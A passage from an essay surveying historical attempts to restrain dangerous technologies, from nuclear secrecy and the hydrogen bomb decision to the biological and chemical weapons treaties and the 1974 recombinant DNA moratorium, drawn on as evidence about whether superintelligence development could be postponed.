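Szilard had more success in 1940, when Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured the same quantity wrongly and gave up on carbon. They tried heavy hydrogen instead but never obtained enough of it. In June, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks a committee of physicists controlled everything that American scientists published on the subject, with no government involvement.

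The scientists kept their results from Germany, which shows that scientists can censor themselves when they are frightened enough. But they continued the research, so this is weak evidence that they would postpone a technology. Szilard himself had already joined Albert Einstein in urging the American government to support the research.

### The bomb project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran its Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence to support this and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. The German physicists did know as much, but at about the same time they concluded that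 a bomb was too large an undertaking for Germany and that nobody else was likely to manage it either.

British intelligence had decided by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while any real possibility of error remained. By June, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was speaking of the race in the past tense to members of Congress. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves accepted this fully only in spring 1945. He wanted near certainty before he would discount the threat, although a plausible suspicion had been enough to speed the project up.

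Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist Wellerstein names who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the race was over. He sailed for home on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed to find out whether their calculations were right, some because the bomb might save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because leaving might harm their careers. Rotblat considered these the scientists with a social conscience and thought the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he could not persuade anyone to follow him.

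Germany may never have mattered as much to the military as to the scientists. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, argues that military planners were already considering targets in the Pacific while the scientists were racing to build the bomb before Germany. A mass resignation in late 1944 might have delayed the bomb, but only President Roosevelt and his closest advisers could have cancelled the project, and they were still fighting Japan and increasingly distrusted the Soviet Union. The project's physicists had also calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, which removed the one danger that might have stopped work regardless of how the war was going.

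By the following summer the dispute had shifted from building the bomb to using it. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before attacking Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. Even if no agreement was possible, they thought America should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. A panel of scientists advising the government rejected their proposal because it thought no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

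Franck and colleagues were sure that other countries would dread nuclear war as much as America did. They wrote that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way of a treaty. In game theory terms, they thought the great powers were in a trust dilemma. Negotiators tested that belief in 1946.

### The plans of 1946

In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling the weapon before it was ready, when neither side would have had one to give up. They refused. By the time talks began, the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working hard to build its own.

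In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and the public administrator David Lilienthal produced the first detailed American plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the committee's main technical adviser. The committee wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could be used to make a bomb, because it did not think inspections would be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no nation would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

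*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it more hawkish. The original committee had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before America had given up anything of comparable value. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both at once.

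Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

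Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore to build a bomb quickly.

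Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin wanted the bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945 and, as Zaidi and Dafoe read the evidence, feared neither the weapon nor an arms race. Soviet cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show him approving a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But the proposal was a response to American criticism, and the accompanying commentary warns against concluding that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said four decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not either. On this evidence, Franck and colleagues were wrong to think that only trust was missing. A similar plan for AI would need leaders who fear the technology more than Stalin feared the bomb.

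### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is the closest nuclear parallel to postponing superintelligence, because expert advisers told a government not to build a weapon that nobody yet had. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and its designers can increase the yield almost without limit by adding cheap fuel.

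The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 surprised most American planners, and Lewis Strauss and others in Washington wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the senior scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chair. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but all eight who were present opposed an all-out programme.

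Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the bomb. They called it a possible weapon of genocide and argued that America could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Fermi and I. I. Rabi, condemned it just as strongly but wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect any test from a distance. The whole committee agreed that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it. A country that broke the pledge could therefore do the theoretical work in secret, but would have to test the weapon before relying on it.

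The same report urged the commission to look into producing more bomb material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the committee was not recommending disarmament. Conditions were about as favourable to restraint as they are likely to be for a weapons decision. In the terms of the racing models, the committee believed that the winner's advantage was small, since fission bombs could already destroy cities, and that the harm to humanity could be immense.

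Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued the opposite to Truman. In the Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss accepts that the weapon would cause mass destruction on an unprecedented scale but replies that people had said much the same of the atomic bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. According to an official who was present, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and decided that America had no choice.

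Neither Truman nor the committee knew how much the Soviet Union had already done. The Soviet dates below come from *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* and *The Race Accelerates*, two 1996 articles by Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who used Soviet archives.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | | Government orders feasibility work on a hydrogen bomb |
| Autumn 1948 | | Andrei Sakharov conceives a layered design |
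| October 1949 | Advisers oppose an all-out programme | |
| January 1950 | Truman orders work to continue | |
| February 1950 | | Government orders a one-megaton bomb by 1954 |
| November 1952 | First two-stage test, about 10 megatons | |
| August 1953 | | Test of Sakharov's layered bomb, about 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | Test of about 15 megatons | |
| November 1955 | | First two-stage test |

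In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel, which makes enormous yields possible. Sakharov's layered bomb of 1953 packed its fuel around an atomic core and could not be scaled up in the same way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out that the Soviet Union was three years behind in comparable designs, not ten months as people often say.

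### Would the Soviet Union have held back too?

Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have pressed ahead with the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had renounced it. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he judged that they would have taken any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, for a clever trick or for stupidity. Archival evidence partly supports him. The Soviet government ordered work on the bomb almost twenty months before Truman's decision to pursue it, so it was not simply responding to that decision.

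But Soviet leaders were responding to what they believed America was doing. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of an early American design. Stalin and his colleagues took it as direct evidence that America might be making major advances, and the June order followed. American scientists had done mostly theoretical work, and more than a year later the General Advisory Committee still could not say whether any design would work. Soviet officials discussed their programme again within four days of Truman's order. A month after the American test of 1952, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project, demanded every possible effort to finish Sakharov's bomb.

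American tests also helped Soviet scientists find the better design. After their success in 1953, they spent time on a larger version of the layered bomb, which proved unpromising. Goncharov writes that news of the American explosion in March 1954 convinced them that an effective high-yield design existed, and that by elimination it had to have two stages. Within about two months, they worked out how to use radiation for the compression. If America had not tested, the Soviet Union would probably still have built Sakharov's bomb, but might have taken years longer to develop the two-stage weapon.

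Soviet physicists had a reason to continue that an American promise would not have removed. In July 1950 the scientific council of their weapons laboratory considered a fission bomb that would have rivalled the layered bomb in yield. The council decided that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because a hydrogen bomb would demonstrate that the physicists had harnessed fusion.

Sakharov was describing a unilateral American renunciation, so his judgement leaves open whether the mutual pledge proposed by Fermi and Rabi could have worked. America could have checked Soviet compliance by watching for tests. Such checking was realistic, because American instruments had already detected the Soviet explosion of August 1949, which the Soviet Union did not announce before Truman revealed it three weeks later (Holloway, 1996). Since Truman never offered such a pledge, nobody knows how Stalin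 would have responded. Stalin's conduct in 1946 suggests that he might have signed while continuing the research, but even a pledge that stopped only the tests would have kept both sides from having a bomb that they knew would work.

The United States could probably have waited safely to see whether the Soviet Union would develop a hydrogen bomb. Its own first two-stage test came 33 months after Truman's order. If it had done nothing until it detected Sakharov's bomb in August 1953 and then taken equally long, it would have tested a two-stage bomb in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union did. The gap would have been shorter if the lack of American tests had slowed Soviet work. Meanwhile, the United States would have had a far larger stock of atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, including a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory,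 concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

Truman could not have made this calculation in January 1950. The Soviet Union had just built an atomic bomb years sooner than many of his advisers had expected, so he had little reason to believe anyone who said it would build the next weapon slowly. Fear of coming second was enough to decide the matter, even though the experts opposed the weapon, its military value was doubtful and waiting would have done little harm. That is more relevant to a forecast about superintelligence than whether he was right.

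### Limits on weapons that already existed

By 1958 all three nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had tested hydrogen bombs, and fallout from the tests was alarming the public. That November, after each had hurried through a last series of tests, they stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium was voluntary, with no inspectors or penalties. It lasted almost three years, although France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

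The negotiators could not agree on how to tell small underground tests from earthquakes, and relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960. Eisenhower had already said the United States considered itself free to resume testing. In July 1961, as a crisis over Berlin deepened, Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists to prepare new tests. Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note saying the tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev publicly told him to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took until April 1962 to return to large-scale testing in the air.

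The three powers had therefore shown that they could stop testing without a treaty, but also that one of them could secretly prepare to resume and gain several months on the others. In 1961 a lead of a few months in testing did not threaten either side with defeat, because the two sides already had thousands of warheads between them. A moratorium on building a new weapon would be more fragile if a few months were enough to finish it.

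The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was more durable. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, and none of them has tested there since. They had failed to agree on a complete ban because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The treaty therefore covered the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and left out underground tests.

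The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended most of the fallout from nuclear tests but did little to slow the development of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The superpowers also had much less to lose in 1963 than in 1949, since both had already shown that their hydrogen bombs worked. The competition had gone far by then. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear warheads by 1959.

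### Countries that never built the bomb

The slow spread of nuclear weapons gives more reason for hope. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time, and by 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

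Many countries that could have built a bomb did not. Sweden worked on a design for years and gave it up in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned secret programmes under American pressure. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and accepts inspections.

These are real cases of restraint before a weapon was built, though fear of the technology was seldom the only reason. Countries also considered the expense and the risk of losing American protection. Sweden was officially neutral, but its planners could reasonably expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union. A country in that position had less to gain from the bomb, and potentially more to lose by building it, than the United States had in 1942 or the Soviet Union had in 1945.

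The record also looks less encouraging when everyone has to hold back. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimated that 40 or more countries could make nuclear weapons. Ten have built them, counting South Africa, so about three-quarters of those able to have held back. At that rate, the chance that ten independent developers of superintelligence would all hold back is under 6 per cent. Mutual reassurance could raise that figure. But many of the countries that gave up the bomb could rely on an ally that had one, and that kind of reassurance is not available if nobody is to build the weapon.

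## Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

Bess counts the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 among the attempts at joint restraint that fell far short, although its terms went further than those of any nuclear agreement. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons unilaterally. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

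### Why the United States stopped

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program and destroy its stocks. Germs take days to cause illness, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so commanders had trouble finding a use for them. The United States also had other ways to deter a germ attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would respond to one with nuclear weapons.

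American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a single aircraft could spread an agent across a very large area. That potential gave the United States a reason to stop, because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries more than it helped the United States, and American research was showing them how to make one.

The Soviet Union had been learning from that research. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that, according to some former Soviet weapons scientists, an article and a book by the American bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury did most to persuade the Soviet government to strengthen its programme in the 1950s. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had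 a forerunner in the American programme.

Nixon also had diplomatic reasons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes the pressure on him, at home and abroad, over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Giving up germ weapons answered some of this criticism while letting the army keep tear gas. In the racing models' terms, the winner's advantage was close to zero, so Nixon's decision is weak evidence of whether a government would give up something it badly wanted.

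### A treaty without inspectors

The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up weapons designed to deliver such germs or toxins. Whether work is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although the same equipment can be used for both.

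Britain had proposed a stricter treaty, but Leitenberg notes that the United States and the Soviet Union removed its ban on research and its provisions for inspecting sites when they negotiated the final text. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but any of the council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation.

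### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that the military considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, helped rescue it. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark by Ovchinnikov that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

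Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the germ weapons programme. They argued that the United States would probably use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of the programme. Soviet scientists were soon trying to alter germs for war, while in 1974 Western geneticists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments.

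Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were ready to start making germs if war with the United States looked likely, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The older part of the programme had already produced weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

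The program achieved less than its size suggested. Its stocks still consisted of ordinary strains, not genetically modified ones. Soviet aircraft could spray germs or drop small germ bombs on Europe or China, but they could not reach the United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put germs in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had therefore broken the treaty to build weapons that could not have defeated the United States, its main rival.

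### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Urals city of 1.2 million people. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. Soviet officials blamed the resulting deaths on contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

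In 1988 two Soviet doctors toured the United States to explain the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to intestinal anthrax. Several of the scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the story plausible but wanted more evidence. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, they were able to go to Sverdlovsk and look for it.

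In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of victims drawn from KGB records. They identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Most had lived or worked in a strip extending about four kilometres from the laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April but hardly ever during the rest of the month. The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

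*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witness estimates of about 105 deaths and an article that gave a figure of as many as a thousand. The team's count of 66 is based on much better evidence.

Sverdlovsk suggests that even a serious accident may not bring a dangerous technology under control. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the Communist Party in the region at the time, said in 1992 that the defence minister had received an order to close the laboratories. Yeltsin later learned that the military had moved them elsewhere and carried on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). Secrecy helped make this possible, since neither the Soviet public nor foreign governments could prove what had gone wrong.

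By 1980, American intelligence suspected that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk had come from a Soviet biological weapons plant, but some allies and independent experts thought its evidence was thin. Under a treaty with inspectors, a foreign team might have gone to Sverdlovsk within weeks. The 1972 ban had no inspectors, and a foreign team didn't get there until 13 years after the outbreak.

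### Defectors and denials

Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to shut the programme down. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up.

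By then Gorbachev had accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile bases under a 1987 treaty, so a government's openness about one weapon was not good evidence of its honesty about another.

In 1992 Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an illegal programme and that the work had continued until that March. He promised to abolish the programme but left the same officers in charge. In September Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on arranging the visits until the talks collapsed in 1996. Three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. Western aid did open many of the civilian sites, which turned to legitimate work. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was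 purely defensive.

### What Soviet leaders believed about America

If Soviet leaders thought the United States was cheating, they may have been in a trust dilemma, and inspections might have led them to comply with the treaty. Former Biopreparat scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had told all of them that the United States had a secret programme, which the Soviet Union had to match. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial.

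Some of the suspicion came from American publications. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet officers knew that such an article in their own journals would almost always mean official approval, and Zilinskas thinks they probably read the American one the same way.

The United States also deceived the Soviet Union. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that America was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether American intelligence had been too clever for its own good.

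Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. He adds that Central Committee documents never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The papers that would settle the matter are still secret.

Zilinskas suggests that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended but may not have told the decision-makers. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. The Politburo left most military questions to the General Staff, and very few officials had clearance to know about germ weapons. The belief that America was cheating therefore benefited the people best placed to spread it, and hardly anyone could challenge them.

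Inspections would have given sceptics in Moscow some evidence to argue with, though perhaps not enough. Smirnov's side could still have said that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, and a tour of empty army laboratories could not have disproved that. Many Soviet officials seem to have taken the American renunciation of biological weapons for a trick, much as Sakharov thought they would have taken an American decision not to build the hydrogen bomb.

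### The failure to add inspections

Other countries cheated besides the Soviet Union. South Africa, a member of the convention from 1975, ran a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1994 the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections. By 2001 the group had a draft that would require countries to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials said it would not catch determined cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence research.

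Two months later the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada with commercially available equipment, to find out how easily terrorists could do the same. The project supported the American claim that small plants are hard to detect, but inspectors might also have asked to see such work.

Negotiators have not produced another draft protocol since. In 2022 the members created a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) leaves the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate unchanged, so the negotiations of the 1990s could in principle resume. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the working group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and scheduled another session for February 2026. NTI's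 *Risky Business* describes the August 2026 session as the second-to-last before a review conference in 2027.

On 7 December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block any change.

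### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the inspections that the germ treaty lacks.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Permanent inspectors | None | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague |
| Declarations | Annual reports, which many members fail to submit | Compulsory lists of stocks, weapons plants and relevant factories |
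| Routine visits | None | Weapons sites and ordinary chemical factories |
| Suspected cheating | Complaint to the Security Council | Inspection at short notice if another member requests it |

OPCW inspectors watched member states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. Inspectors could confirm the destruction because the stocks were bulky and their owners had declared them.

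Inspectors have had much less success with chemical weapons that governments hid than with those they declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

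Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (*Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

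### How much inspections explain

Inspectors are better at finding large programmes than small ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a country has 500 sites that could make germ weapons, and 45 of them do. Inspectors visit 20 sites a year at random and recognise illegal work half the time. They have about a 60 per cent chance of catching the country in the first year and a 94 per cent chance within three years. If only one site is illegal, their chance is about 2 per cent a year and 18 per cent over a decade. On these assumptions, even mediocre inspections would probably have exposed the Soviet programme long before Pasechnik did, but they could easily have missed a single laboratory making poison for assassins.

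Inspections do not explain the whole difference between the treaties, however. The Soviet Union might never have signed the germ treaty if it had required inspections. By the time governments agreed on the chemical treaty, the Cold War was over and Washington and Moscow had already decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Germs are also easier to hide, since a laboratory can destroy its cultures before a visit and grow new ones from a single vial. How well inspectors could police a ban on superintelligence would depend partly on whether building a superintelligent machine still took large, conspicuous data centres.

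Both treaties also required fairly small sacrifices. The nuclear powers still had a stronger weapon, and chemical and drug companies could go on selling nearly all their products. Postponing superintelligence would mean going without a machine that might be more powerful than any existing weapon, and frontier companies would have to hold off on building what several of them were founded to build. Governments would have more reason to cheat, and companies would have more valuable secrets to keep from inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected inspections partly to protect its drug companies, even though it had given up biological weapons more than 30 years earlier.

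Governments could also demand stricter inspections for superintelligent machines than they ever wanted for biological weapons, because the stakes are higher. The biological and chemical weapons treaties don't show whether this would happen, because no major power believed that a rival's germs or nerve gas could leave it permanently defeated.

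## Biologists' voluntary moratoria

Scientists sometimes stop dangerous work without waiting for a treaty. Leo Szilard failed to persuade physicists to keep fission secret in 1939, but in 1974 a small group of American biologists persuaded colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic experiments. Biologists have since tried to halt work on more transmissible viruses, inherited changes to human genes, and mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

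### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it every time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. By the summer of 1973 the method was simple enough for many laboratories to use, and scientists at a research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy asked Berg to lead the inquiry.

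Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

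The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of its members, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone. The deferral was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The committee also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists knew that a review was only months away.

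Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken it to gain a few months' lead on a discovery. But to get credit, its scientists would have had to publish, which would have revealed the violation to colleagues who were complying. The need to publish did not restrain secret work, such as the Soviet attempts to alter germs for war.

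### Asilomar and the return to work

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

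| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New types of organism that seem unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
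| High | Organisms that might do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria rigorously tested for inability to escape |

Scientists who used moderate containment and weakened bacteria could now link animal virus DNA to bacterial DNA, which the 1974 letter had asked them not to do. They were still to defer experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of a culture that might make a harmful product.

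The decision to resume work rested on very little measurement. The organisers wrote that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world. They said that physical containment could reduce the chance of a dangerous organism escaping but not eliminate it. They were confident mainly because of a plan to breed crippled bacteria, which they thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The 1974 letter had offered two ways to end the moratorium, and the scientists took the one that did not require them to know how large the danger was. They resumed work after seven months, relying on expert judgement and containment without a guarantee of safety.

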